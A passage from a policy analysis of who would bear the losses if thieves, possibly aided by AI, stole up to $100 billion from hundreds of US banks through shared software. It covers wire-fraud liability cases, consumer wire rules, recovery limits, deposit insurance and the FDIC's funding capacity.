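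Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm, lost $440,000 in a single wire to Cyprus after hackers stole its online banking login. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", which requires one employee to enter a wire and another to approve it. Choice had declined it, according to Krebs on Security's *Missouri Court Rules Against $440,000 Cyberheist Victim* (2013). In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit left Choice with the whole loss and let the bank pursue its legal fees. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that lawyers expected the fee ruling to discourage other victims from suing.

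A bank can also lose even if its security procedure was reasonable. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica* (2011), an employee of a Michigan manufacturer typed the company's login into a fake bank website. Within hours, thieves sent 93 wires totaling about $1.9 million, and the bank failed to recover about $560,000 of it. The company had made only two wires in the previous two years. A federal judge had already found the procedure commercially reasonable, but ruled that Comerica hadn't proved its good faith, because a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the wires sooner.

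### When AI defeats a procedure that was reasonable last year

Suppose a bank telephones a firm's treasurer to confirm every wire above $50,000. Thieves divert the call and answer it with an AI copy of the treasurer's voice. The bank has followed its procedure exactly, so the outcome depends on whether the procedure was still reasonable.

The bank's best argument is that the listed factors are comparative. The judge considers what similar banks use and what else the bank offered, but the factors don't include how often the procedure fails. If every small bank relies on telephone calls, then telephone calls are in general use, so a weakness that all the banks share could help each of them in court.

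The customer would cite Patco in response, where following the regulators' guidelines wasn't enough for a bank that ignored its own alarms. The statute doesn't fix the standard as of the day the customer signed the agreement. Officials have been publicly warning banks about AI since the spring of 2026, so a bank would have trouble claiming it was surprised. This is only a guess, but the law seems more likely to favor banks in the first mass theft of a given kind than in a second one six months later.

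### Who would bear the $25 billion

In the test case the thieves get in through the bank's software, which helps the business customers' claims. An order that thieves insert directly into the bank's system never went through the agreed security procedure, so the bank can't prove that it followed the procedure. If the records do show a valid login, the customer has to prove that the login didn't leak from its side. That is normally hard, but a theft that hit several hundred banks in one weekend through the same software would be strong evidence that it didn't.

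So the banks would probably owe nearly all of the $25 billion, or $62.5 million each if 400 banks shared it evenly. If customers who couldn't prove their case bore a fifth of the loss, they would lose $5 billion. The business share is $2.5 billion in the smaller variant and $250 billion in the larger one.

Businesses would wait much longer than consumers for the money. Patco waited about three years for its appeal ruling. At 4 percent interest, a year's delay on $25 billion would cost the banks a total of $1 billion, so a bank short of cash would have good reason to dispute every claim. Clarkston's *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks* advises banks to document reasonable procedures and follow them consistently, but in a mass theft the documents might be stored in the software that the thieves broke into.

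### Consumer wires and the Citibank case

Article 4A can also govern consumers' transfers, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes most wires. New York's attorney general is trying to narrow that exclusion in a suit against Citibank. The state alleges that the bank made customers whose money was stolen sign affidavits before it would investigate, and failed to credit or reimburse them, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Reverses Course, Withdrawing “Unprecedented” EFTA Interpretation*.

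New York argues that an online wire consists of separate transfers, one from the customer's account to the bank and another from that bank to a second bank, and that only the transfer between banks is exempt. Citibank argues that the whole wire is a single transfer. Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025) reported that Judge Paul Oetken let the claim go ahead in January 2025, reasoning that Congress had meant to protect consumers from sophisticated frauds and that banks were better placed to bear the risk. The CFPB had backed New York in 2024 and later moved to withdraw its support.

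The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed to hear Citibank's appeal in September 2025, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). At the argument on April 6, 2026, the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). In May, Cozen O'Connor expected a decision by the end of the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers*, 2026), but the court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. Courts elsewhere disagree, and some in California have sided with the banks.

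Citibank has the stronger historical argument, since courts and regulators treated wires as exempt for decades. New York's reading fits the wording of the exclusion reasonably well, because the exclusion refers to transfers that banks make over interbank networks. In the test case, the ruling would mostly affect when consumers are repaid, since those robbed through the bank's own software should win under Article 4A anyway. But if a quarter of the $60 billion was stolen by wire and Citibank prevailed, banks would owe $15 billion less in provisional credits in the first two weeks.

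### Getting the money back

These rules allocate the loss that remains after banks have stopped or recovered what they can. Under New York's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a customer can cancel an order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting it. After acceptance, the customer can cancel only if the bank agrees or a payment-system rule allows it. If the payee's bank has accepted an unauthorized order and then agrees to cancel it, that bank can recover the money from the payee only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. A dealer who had shipped $5 million of gold to the thieves in good faith could probably keep the payment.

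The time limits differ widely between payment systems. ACH, the network for payroll and bills, processes payments in batches. Fedwire moves large sums between banks one payment at a time. FedNow and RTP are the two main instant payment networks.

| Payment | When it settles | Time limit for getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| ACH debit (the payee pulls the money) from a consumer account | Same or next banking day, usually | 60 days, if unauthorized |
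| ACH debit from a business account | Same or next banking day, usually | Two banking days, if unauthorized |
| ACH credit (the payer sends the money) | Same day to two banking days | Five banking days for errors such as duplicates; for fraud, the sending bank can only ask |
| Fedwire | At once, when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank | No right of return; the receiving bank may agree to one |
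| FedNow and RTP | Within seconds, at any hour | No right of return; the receiving bank may agree to one |
| Cryptocurrency | Minutes to about an hour | No right of return; an exchange or a token's issuer may freeze it |

Thieves inside a bank's software would send money rather than pull it, so the generous limits on debits wouldn't help much. The weekend would help the banks more, because Fedwire closes on Friday evening and reopens on Sunday evening, and ACH doesn't settle on Saturdays or Sundays. A bank that discovered the theft on Saturday could still cancel the wires waiting in the queue. Thieves who wanted to move money before then would have to use instant payments, which are limited to $10 million each, and banks often set much lower limits.

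### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On February 4, 2016, hackers inside the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out $951 million from the central bank's account, according to PCIJ's *What went before the Bangladesh Bank heist* (2020). The New York Fed paid $101 million and blocked about $850 million. The block was partly luck. By most accounts, the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Manila bank branch matched the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, which prompted a closer look.

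Of the $101 million, $20 million went to a bank in Sri Lanka, which returned it, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The other $81 million went to four accounts at the Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) that had been dormant since they were opened nine months earlier. On February 8, a public holiday in the Philippines, Bangladesh asked RCBC to stop the payments, but by the time staff saw the message the branch had already processed withdrawals of about $58 million. Most of the money passed through Manila casinos, and Bangladesh had recovered only $15.25 million by November, according to Fortune (2016).

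| | Amount | Share of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | $951 million | 100% |
| Blocked in New York | $850 million | 89% |
| Returned from Sri Lanka | $20 million | 2% |
| Recovered from the Philippines by November 2016 | $15.25 million | 2% |
| Still missing | $65.75 million | 7% |

In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, a Philippine bank. Bangladesh Post's *$81m seized from Philippine bank over Bangladesh Bank heist* (2025) described the money as already seized, while The Financial Express reported only an order, which RCBC may well resist.

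To end up with $100 billion, thieves in the test case would have to try to steal about $1.4 trillion if they kept only 7 percent of it. At the Binance rate, as calculated earlier, they would have to try to steal $123 billion.

### Does moving the money out limit the theft?

Many people who work on fraud would say that breaking in is easier than finding accounts to receive the stolen money. The Manila accounts took about $20 million each, and thieves would need about 4,900 accounts like them to receive $100 billion. Ordinary "mule" accounts, whose holders pass stolen money along, would attract attention at much smaller amounts. If each could take $50,000, the thieves would need two million of them. Receiving banks can freeze suspicious deposits, and the FBI can ask them to. Small banks also don't hold enough cash for the test case, which takes an average of $212.5 million from each of 400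 banks. The $1 billion bank described earlier has only $150 million. The thieves would have to hit larger banks or make their victims borrow.

On the other hand, the New York Fed had hours to review 35 unusual orders, while banks have only seconds to check an instant payment. Fedwire averaged 886,695 transfers a day in the first quarter of 2026, at more than $5 million each, according to Mueller, so a $100 billion theft would take about 19,000 ordinary-looking transfers. Thieves who controlled several hundred banks could also route the money through real customers' accounts, which would make the first transfers look like normal business and reduce the number of mule accounts they had to open. They could use AI to split payments and reroute them whenever a bank froze an account. Banks could not recall the money once it had been converted to cryptocurrency.

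The limits on moving money look weakest for a theft of $10 billion, which is only about twice what the Binance thieves kept. They look much stronger at $100 billion, because the thieves would have to find people to sell them that much cryptocurrency, gold or other assets before the banks reopen on Monday. An unrecovered loss of $1 trillion would require far more buyers and receiving accounts than any known theft has used, and it is hard to see how even very capable AI could find them in a weekend.

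## When a theft triggers deposit insurance

A bank pays refunds under Regulation E and Article 4A from its own capital and cash, and deposit insurance plays no part as long as the bank can pay. The FDIC tells depositors in its brochure that insurance protects them against a bank's failure but "does not protect against losses due to theft or fraud", which other laws cover. In the test case, the FDIC would start paying only if the refunds, or the withdrawals that followed the theft, caused a bank to fail.

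### How a theft becomes a failure

The $1 billion bank from the earlier example has $100 million of capital, $150 million in cash and $900 million of debts, split here into $850 million of deposits and $50 million owed to other lenders. Thieves send $102 million, or 12 percent of deposits, out of its customers' accounts.

On Saturday night the bank's books look healthy. The software has recorded the payments as ordinary withdrawals, so cash and deposits have both fallen by $102 million. The bank has $898 million of assets and appears to owe $798 million, so its $100 million of capital seems intact. The loss shows up when the bank accepts that it still owes its customers the money. After it restores their balances, it owes $900 million against $898 million of assets and has no capital left.

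Regulators have to act before that point. Federal law sorts banks by several capital ratios, and the table uses the simplest, capital as a share of assets.

| Stolen money the bank restores | Share of deposits | Capital left | Capital as a share of assets | What happens below this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52.6 million | 6.2% | $47.4 million | 5% | The bank no longer counts as "well capitalized" and needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
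| $62.5 million | 7.4% | $37.5 million | 4% | The bank is "undercapitalized" and must give regulators a plan to rebuild its capital |
| $81.6 million | 9.6% | $18.4 million | 2% | The bank is "critically undercapitalized", and regulators must normally take it over within 90 days |
| $100 million | 11.8% | Nothing | 0% | The bank is insolvent |

Regulators can postpone a takeover if they and the FDIC agree that another approach would work better, and the owners can use the 90 days to look for new capital. But if a bank runs out of cash, the state or federal agency that chartered it can close it the same day and appoint the FDIC as receiver. As receiver, the FDIC takes over the bank and pays its creditors from what is left.

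The average loss in the test case, $212.5 million per bank, is more than twice the $1 billion bank's capital. A bank with the same 10 percent capital ratio would need about $2.6 billion of assets to repay that much and stay above the 2 percent line. In the $10 billion variant, the average loss is $21.25 million, which would leave the $1 billion bank with capital of about 8 percent. In the $1 trillion variant, a bank would need about $26 billion of assets to survive an average loss. Thieves wouldn't spread the losses evenly, though, so even the smallest variant would probably cause a few banks to fail.

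A theft has triggered deposit insurance once recently, on a very small scale. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, embezzled about $47 million and wired it to cryptocurrency scammers. The bank had only $139 million of assets. Kansas regulators closed it on a Friday in July. Another Kansas bank took over all the deposits, the branches reopened on Monday, and depositors lost nothing. The Federal Reserve's inspector general put the cost to the FDIC's fund at $54.2 million. But Hanes had taken the bank's own money and no customer's balance had changed, so the FDIC didn't have to decide whether a stolen balance is still insured.

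### Is a stolen balance still an insured deposit?

Suppose thieves take $5,000 from a customer's $8,000 checking account, and the bank fails before it puts the money back. Is the customer's insured deposit $8,000 or $3,000?

The wording of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act supports the $8,000 figure. The Act defines a deposit as the unpaid balance of money that a bank received or holds in the usual course of business and "for which it has given or is obligated to give credit", conditionally or unconditionally, to an account. A bank that owes a refund under Regulation E seems to be obligated to give credit, and a provisional credit fits the word "conditionally" quite well.

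The act's purpose supports the same conclusion. In *FDIC v. Philadelphia Gear* (1986), the Supreme Court refused insurance to a company that held a bank's standby letter of credit, a promise to pay if the company's customer didn't. The letter was backed only by the customer's contingent promise, and nobody had put money into the bank. The Court reasoned that Congress meant to protect money people had actually entrusted to banks, as the theft victim did with $8,000.

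The argument for $3,000 is that the FDIC's rule on failed banks starts from the ledger balance at the end of the day of failure, which is $3,000. The FDIC could treat the other $5,000 as an unresolved complaint against the bank rather than as part of the account.

If the bank credited the $5,000 before it failed, even provisionally, the ledger shows $8,000 and the FDIC would start from that figure. No court appears to have decided what happens when a bank fails after a mass theft without having credited the victims. If the records clearly showed the theft, the FDIC would probably accept the $8,000, though the customer couldn't count on it. The definition of a deposit favors that reading, and refusing would mean telling thousands of theft victims that their stolen money was not a deposit.

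If a quarter of the 400 banks failed before crediting anyone, about $15 billion of consumer balances would depend on the answer. A customer with an insured deposit usually gets the money by the next business day. A customer with only a claim for damages has to file it with the receiver, which must allow at least 90 days for filing and can then take 180 days to decide. These claims also rank behind all deposits, and the customer may well get nothing if the bank is insolvent.

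This gives the managers of a failing bank an incentive to credit every claim without investigating, because customers will be much better off if the bank credits their claims before it closes. Some of those claims would be mistaken or false, and the FDIC would have to find them afterwards. It can demand proof from depositors before it pays. A depositor who disagrees with its final decision has 60 days to sue in federal court, where the judge would generally defer to the agency unless the decision was unreasonable.

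### When the records are wrong

The FDIC relies heavily on the failed bank's records. Under part 330 of its rules, it presumes that a deposit belongs to whoever the account records show as the owner. Clear records bind the depositor, but the FDIC may consider other evidence if they are unclear. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act also lets the FDIC refuse a claimant whose name isn't in the records if accepting the claim would increase total insured deposits. The FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Timely Deposit Insurance Determination* (2019) cites both provisions.

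These provisions deal with who owns an account, not how much should be in it. They don't hurt the ordinary theft victim, whose name is on the account, but they could hurt a customer whose money thieves had moved into someone else's account at the same bank. If $200,000 of that customer's money was still there when the bank failed, the bank's records would clearly name the wrong person as its owner.

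Large banks have to meet stricter standards. Part 370 of the FDIC's rules requires banks with two million or more accounts to build systems that can calculate the insured amount in every account within 24 hours of a failure (Gayed, 2026, *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks*). It covers 31 banks with about $11.8 trillion of deposits. An older rule, section 360.9, covers 117 smaller institutions, which give the FDIC their data in a standard format so that the FDIC can do the calculation. That rule applies only to banks with at least $2 billion of deposits and either 250,000 accounts or $20 billion of assets, so neither rule covers the $1 billion bank.

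On October 30, 2026, the FDIC's board voted to propose repealing part 370 and moving most of the 31 banks to a stricter version of section 360.9. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill had described the plan in June, according to Orrick (2026). The FDIC says its own systems have improved enough to make the banks' calculators unnecessary. Part 370 stays in force until the agency adopts a final rule, and the public can comment until January 4, 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

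The repeal would make little difference to the small banks in the test case, and a calculator wouldn't help much with altered records because it would be working from the wrong balances. But the proposal puts more of the work on the FDIC, which would have to handle several hundred small banks at once. In all of 2010, the worst year after the financial crisis, 157 banks failed.

If thieves had changed the ledgers, the FDIC would need evidence from other sources. The Federal Reserve keeps its own records of Fedwire and many ACH payments, which would show that money left the bank but not whether the customer had ordered the payment. Some banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry program whose members copy their account records to a protected vault every night, and a copy from the Friday before the theft would be very useful. Customers would also have their statements. Part 330 excludes account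 statements from its definition of deposit account records, but that definition is for deciding ownership, and the FDIC could still accept a statement as proof of a balance.

It is not settled what the FDIC would do if these sources conflicted or a bank had no good copy. It could pay the undisputed part of each account first and hold back the rest. A family with $8,000 on its last statement and nothing on the ledger would then get nothing at first.

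### Money that insurance would not reach

The insurance limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each ownership category, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's help page *Are the deposits in my bank insured?*. Categories include single accounts, joint accounts and some retirement accounts. A married couple can have $1 million covered at one bank, with $250,000 in each spouse's own account and $500,000 in a joint one. A company's accounts at one bank are usually covered for $250,000 in total.

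Suppose a company has $900,000 at the bank that lost $102 million. It gets $250,000 at once. For the other $650,000, it has to wait for a share of what the FDIC collects. If the bank's loans and bonds sell for 90 percent of their value, the FDIC will have $813 million, including cash, to cover $850 million of deposits, and the company will lose about $28,000 before the costs of the receivership. If the other lenders hold collateral, they get their $50 million first and the company loses about $67,000. The loss is modest, but the company could miss several payrolls while it waits for the rest of its money.

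The question about stolen balances matters much less for this company. If thieves had taken $400,000 of its $900,000, the remaining $500,000 would already exceed the insurance limit, so the $400,000 refund would be uninsured either way. The answer would only determine whether the company's claim to the refund ranked with depositors' claims or behind them.

Companies can avoid the limit by using reciprocal deposit networks, in which banks swap pieces of large deposits so that each piece stays under $250,000. The company in the example could keep $225,000 at each of four banks. The limit applies separately at each bank, so the company would be covered even if a correlated theft caused all four to fail. In August the FDIC loosened the rules on how many of these deposits a bank can hold before they count as brokered, according to ICBA (2026), a community bank trade group that had lobbied for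 the change.

Deposit insurance also wouldn't cover losses that Article 4A leaves with business customers, even if their banks failed. If a bank doesn't owe a refund, it isn't "obligated to give credit", so there is no deposit to insure. A company whose dispute was still open when its bank closed would have to make its case to the FDIC instead.

### Money held through an app

Many people keep money in apps run by companies that aren't banks. These companies pool their customers' money in accounts at insured banks, where each customer can have up to $250,000 of "pass-through" insurance. The insurance pays only if the bank fails and the records show how much each customer owns.

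Synapse Financial Technologies, which kept such records for a number of apps and connected them with several banks, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, after a dispute with one of the banks cut off access to Synapse's systems, more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The banks' records didn't match Synapse's, and the bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. Deposit insurance didn't cover the shortfall because no bank had failed, though many customers had believed that the FDIC insured their money.

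That fall the FDIC proposed a rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), that would require banks to keep accurate records of who owned the money in such accounts. The proposal was meant to let banks and the FDIC quickly work out what each customer was owed if a bank or its partner failed, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC proposes to strengthen custodial deposit account recordkeeping in bank-fintech partnerships* (2024).

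On November 17, 2026, the FDIC's board approved another proposal on custodial deposits, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026). Unlike the 2024 proposal, it would carry out the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, and its purpose may also differ. Williams (2026), in *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto*, reported that financial technology companies might gain the most from the act's custodial deposit provision. If a rule made it easier for apps to place money at banks, more money would depend on the apps' records, which would not necessarily improve.

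If thieves in the test case altered the app company's ledger but the bank survived, app customers would get no deposit insurance payment, as happened with Synapse, and the company might be too small to refund them. If the bank also failed, the FDIC would need the app's records before it could pay them.

### Runs on banks that nobody robbed

A bank run normally starts because depositors fear that their bank will fail, and deposit insurance stops most people from joining in. A mass theft would also make depositors fear that their money will be stolen, which deposit insurance doesn't address. Someone with $20,000 in a small bank is fully insured against its failure, but could still sensibly move the money if the bank uses the same software as banks that were just robbed, because a refund under Regulation E could take two weeks. Uninsured depositors would have reason to fear both theft and bank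 failure.

Customers can't easily find out which software their bank uses or whether it has fixed the flaw. Many would probably move their money to the largest banks, which often run their own systems. Every small bank could then lose deposits, including those the thieves couldn't have entered.

Suppose the $1 billion bank was never robbed but still faced a run. Its $150 million of cash would cover about 18 percent of its deposits, after which it would have to borrow or sell assets. The Federal Reserve lends to sound banks against collateral through its discount window. If the bank had already pledged half of its $850 million of loans and bonds, and the Fed lent 80 percent of their value, it could borrow $340 million. Together, the cash and the loan would cover 58 percent of its deposits. A bank that had pledged nothing in advance would have to complete the paperwork for pledging collateral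 during the run.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning. The bank couldn't get enough collateral to the Fed in time. The government then protected all its depositors, but it has no duty to do so again. Hill concluded from this in June that banks can't always sell securities fast enough to meet withdrawals (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). Hill also acknowledged that the Fed's discount window still has a "stigma problem", because banks avoid borrowing that makes them look weak. The stigma might be weaker after a mass theft, when hundreds of banks would have the same innocent reason to borrow.

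Fed lending would help the robbed banks less. A loan supplies cash but doesn't replace lost capital, and federal law discourages the Fed from lending for long to undercapitalized banks.

*Cyber Runs* (2019), by Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger, found that twelve of the most important American financial institutions held enough liquid assets to survive a fairly extreme run by their wholesale lenders. Duffie and Younger worried more about payments stopping, and suggested a standby payments bank that could take over if a large bank went down. Their finding is reassuring about the largest institutions, but it is weak evidence that a $1 billion bank could survive if its customers moved their money to those institutions.

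In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee simulated attacks on the wholesale payment network. They found that disruption that began only at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the system. They also identified shared technology suppliers as a danger, because these connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other.

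*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), by Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, examines a multi-day attack on a company that provided technology to banks. The company's clients struggled to send payments over Fedwire, so other banks received less money than they expected. Some of those banks drew down their reserves, smaller ones borrowed from the discount window, and larger ones borrowed from other banks. The damage spread no further, partly because the Fed kept Fedwire open longer. This suggests that the system can absorb a technical failure at a shared supplier, but the payments were late rather than stolen, and depositors had no reason to panic.

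### AI agents and the speed of a run

In a speech in Milan on November 16, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the possibility that AI agents could make a bank run faster (Barr 2026, *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

In a speech, Fed Governor Barr warned that AI agents might notice a difference in interest rates, or signs that a bank was in trouble, and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This could speed up runs that already happen within minutes, according to a Chinese report of the speech, 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). Barr wants banks to verify that customers have consented to specific actions, and he wants technical limits on what agents can do.

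MIT economist Simon Johnson said at a congressional hearing that he expected deposits to leave within seconds once AI agents had spotted a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

For now, several things would slow such a run. Some of the largest banks don't let outside agents move money, banks cap the size of instant payments, and most customers haven't given an agent control of their savings. Agents could even calm some runs, since an agent can quickly check that a $20,000 balance is under the insurance limit, which a frightened person might not do. But that check wouldn't show whether thieves could get into the bank. If many agents ran on the same few models and read the same news about a flaw in shared software, they might all move money out of the same banks at once, before the banks had a weekend to arrange loans.

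## How much money the FDIC could raise

The Deposit Insurance Fund held $161.1 billion on June 30, 2026, nearly twice the $85 billion that thieves take from bank accounts in the test case. But the fund pays only when banks fail, so its costs could range from nothing to several times the amount stolen. If hundreds of small banks fail, the FDIC has to find the money for all their insured deposits, including those that were not stolen.

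### What the fund holds

The FDIC measures the fund by its reserve ratio, the balance divided by all insured deposits. The ratio was 1.48 percent at midyear, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026), which implies insured deposits of about $10.9 trillion. It was up from 1.43 percent three months earlier, partly because insured deposits shrank slightly, according to an FDIC statement quoted by Crane Data. Uninsured deposits grew by $317.4 billion over the same quarter.

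The legal minimum is 1.35 percent, or about $147 billion, so the fund had roughly $14 billion more than required. If the ratio falls below the minimum, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it, normally within eight years. The FDIC also sets a long-run target, which it kept at 2 percent for 2026, according to regreport.info's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). It chose 2 percent in 2010, after calculating that a fund of about that size would have stayed above zero through the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s and those that began in 2008. Both waves came from bad loans and took years to work through, so the target is not a very good guide to how much the fund would need after a theft that takes a weekend.

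Missing the target has no legal consequence. Reaching it would take about $218 billion, and the fund grew by only $16.8 billion in 2025.

At the end of 2025, the FDIC had about $126 billion it could spend quickly, out of a balance of $153.9 billion. *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025) listed $28.0 billion of cash and $98.2 billion of Treasury securities. The FDIC could sell the Treasuries within days. Most of the rest of the balance was money it expected to collect from banks that had already failed.

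The fund can easily handle ordinary bank failures. United Fidelity, a bank with $5.9 billion of assets, collapsed in late November 2026 after its apartment loans went bad. The fund lost $1.83 billion (Mark 2026, *United Fidelity collapses*), just over 1 percent of its mid-year balance.

### Where more money would come from

The FDIC's normal income is the regular assessment, a quarterly premium based roughly on each bank's assets minus its capital. Riskier banks pay a higher rate. Regular assessments brought in $12.4 billion in 2025. The FDIC's board can raise rates by up to 0.02 percentage points without writing a new rule. The full increase would add about $5 billion a year.

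The FDIC can also charge a special assessment, and the law sets no maximum, but the money comes in slowly. It imposed one after the bank failures of March 2023 and had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025, with another $2.0 billion still to come, according to Gentry.

The FDIC can raise cash faster by ordering banks to prepay several years of regular premiums. Three years at the 2025 level would raise about $37 billion. A bank records the prepayment as an asset, so its capital doesn't fall at once. The fund's balance doesn't rise at once either, because the FDIC hasn't yet earned the premiums. Prepayment therefore gives the FDIC cash but doesn't offset its losses, and it takes cash out of banks that may be facing a run.

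The FDIC may also borrow from the banks it insures, or from the Federal Financing Bank, a government body that lends Treasury money to federal agencies. In the early 1990s it borrowed more than $10 billion from the Federal Financing Bank to finance bank closures, and it repaid the debt by 1993. More recently, it has had an agreement to sell the Federal Financing Bank up to $100 billion of its notes.

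As a last source, the FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion directly from the Treasury. It has to agree a repayment schedule with the Treasury and repay the loan from assessments on banks. In principle, then, the banking industry pays for all of these sources and taxpayers only advance the money, unless the debt is more than the banks can repay.

### The ceiling on what the FDIC can owe

Federal law limits the fund's total obligations, including its borrowing and any guarantees other than deposit insurance:

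ceiling = cash + 90% of the market value of the fund's other assets + the $100 billion Treasury line

At the end of 2025 the fund had $28.0 billion of cash and $133.0 billion of other assets. If the accounting values matched market values, the ceiling was 28.0 + (0.9 × 133.0) + 100, or about $248 billion. It would be nearly $10 billion higher if the FDIC treated its Treasuries as cash. The fund already owed about $7 billion, but its balance grew by about the same amount in the first half of 2026, so it probably has room for a little under $250 billion of new obligations.

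When the FDIC spends money it expects to recover, the ceiling falls by less than the amount spent. Suppose it pays $1 billion to the depositors of a failed bank and expects to get $900 million back. Its cash falls by $1 billion, but its claim on the failed bank counts for 90% of the expected recovery, or $810 million, so the ceiling falls by only $190 million. This makes the ceiling fairly loose for failures in which the bank still has its assets.

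### Cash paid out and money lost

The FDIC pays insured depositors at once and then recovers what it can by selling the failed bank's assets. It needs enough cash to cover the full payout, but it loses only the part it doesn't recover.

The $1 billion bank from the earlier example has $150 million of cash and $850 million of loans and bonds. It owes $850 million to depositors and $50 million to other lenders. Assume that insurance covers every deposit, that the other lenders hold collateral and get paid first, and that the loans and bonds sell for 90 percent of their value.

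If a run takes all the bank's cash and regulators close it, $700 million of deposits remain. The FDIC pays out that $700 million, sells the loans and bonds for $765 million and pays the other lenders $50 million. That leaves $715 million to cover the payout, so the FDIC loses nothing apart from its costs.

If thieves take $102 million and the bank fails after restoring its customers' balances, the FDIC has to pay out $850 million. It collects $813 million, as in the earlier example, and has $763 million left after the other lenders take their $50 million, so it loses $87 million. The two outcomes differ by $102 million, the amount the thieves took.

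Bad loans can also cost the fund a lot, as they did at United Fidelity, but a receiver can usually sell a building that a borrower has stopped paying for, whereas it can't sell stolen cash.

The FDIC rarely pays out the full amount. It usually finds a healthy bank to take over the deposits along with some or all of the assets, and pays that bank the difference. After 2008 it often promised to cover most of the buyer's future losses on the loans, which persuaded buyers to take them and reduced the cash the FDIC needed up front. This approach depends on finding enough buyers.

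### The three sizes of theft against the banks' own money

The fund loses nothing until the robbed banks have used up their capital. All insured banks together have about $2.5 trillion in capital and earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to FDIC (2026). The table assumes that the banks owe refunds for everything stolen from consumer and business accounts.

| | $10 billion variant | $100 billion test case | $1 trillion variant |
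|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen from bank accounts | $8.5 billion | $85 billion | $850 billion |
| Compared with the Deposit Insurance Fund | 5% | 53% | 5.3 times |
| Compared with all bank capital | 0.3% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Time for all banks to earn it | 9 days | 12 weeks | 2.4 years |
| Time for all community banks to earn it | 3 months | 2.4 years | 24 years |

For the banking industry as a whole, the losses in the test case would amount to a bad quarter. Even the $1 trillion variant, spread over every bank in proportion to its size, would lower average capital only from about 9.5 percent of assets to about 6.5 percent, which most banks would survive.

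But the victims in the test case are small and mid-sized banks, which the last row of the table represents better. The 3,818 community banks make up 90 percent of insured banks but earned $8.7 billion in the second quarter, less than a tenth of the industry's profit. At that rate, 400 average community banks would need about 23 years to earn $85 billion.

### Which banks the thieves hit

The fund's loss depends more on who the victims are than on the total stolen. The next table shows this with invented thefts. Each bank starts with capital equal to 10 percent of its assets, except the giant, which has $350 billion in capital, about as much as JPMorgan Chase. To isolate the effect of the theft, the table assumes the failed banks' loans and bonds sell at full value.

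| Stolen from banks | Victims | Loss per bank | Capital per bank | Failures | Loss to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $85 billion | One giant bank | $85 billion | $350 billion | 0 | Nothing |
| $85 billion | 400 banks with $5 billion of assets | $212.5 million | $500 million | 0 | Nothing |
| $85 billion | 85 banks with $5 billion of assets | $1 billion | $500 million | 85 | $42.5 billion |
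| $85 billion | 400 banks with $1 billion of assets | $212.5 million | $100 million | 400 | $45 billion |
| $8.5 billion | 40 banks with $1 billion of assets | $212.5 million | $100 million | 40 | $4.5 billion |

A $10 billion theft from a few dozen small banks could cost the FDIC's insurance fund billions, while a $100 billion theft from mid-sized banks might cost it nothing.

The costliest case involves 400 banks of $1 billion each. If their loans and bonds sold for only 90 percent of their value, which is more realistic when so many banks' assets are sold at once, the fund's loss would rise from $45 billion to $79 billion. That would leave the fund with about $82 billion, or 0.75 percent of insured deposits, so it would survive, but the FDIC would need a restoration plan.

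The FDIC would have more trouble raising the cash than absorbing the loss. If insurance covered all the deposits and no buyers came forward, it would have to pay out $850 million at each of 400 banks, or $340 billion. It has roughly $126 billion. The Treasury line would bring that to $226 billion, and the other $114 billion would have to come from the Federal Financing Bank or from banks. The ceiling would allow this, because the FDIC would then hold claims on the failed banks worth about $261 billion, and 90 percent of that counts. But the FDIC would have to value the loans of 400 banks quickly, and if attackers had altered the records, nobody would know exactly what the loans were worth.

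The same approach fails in the $1 trillion variant. If the victims were 400 banks with $5 billion of assets each, the loss beyond their capital would be $650 billion. The fund and the Treasury credit line total about $261 billion, so Congress would have to provide more or depositors would have to wait.

### Losses the banks haven't yet recorded

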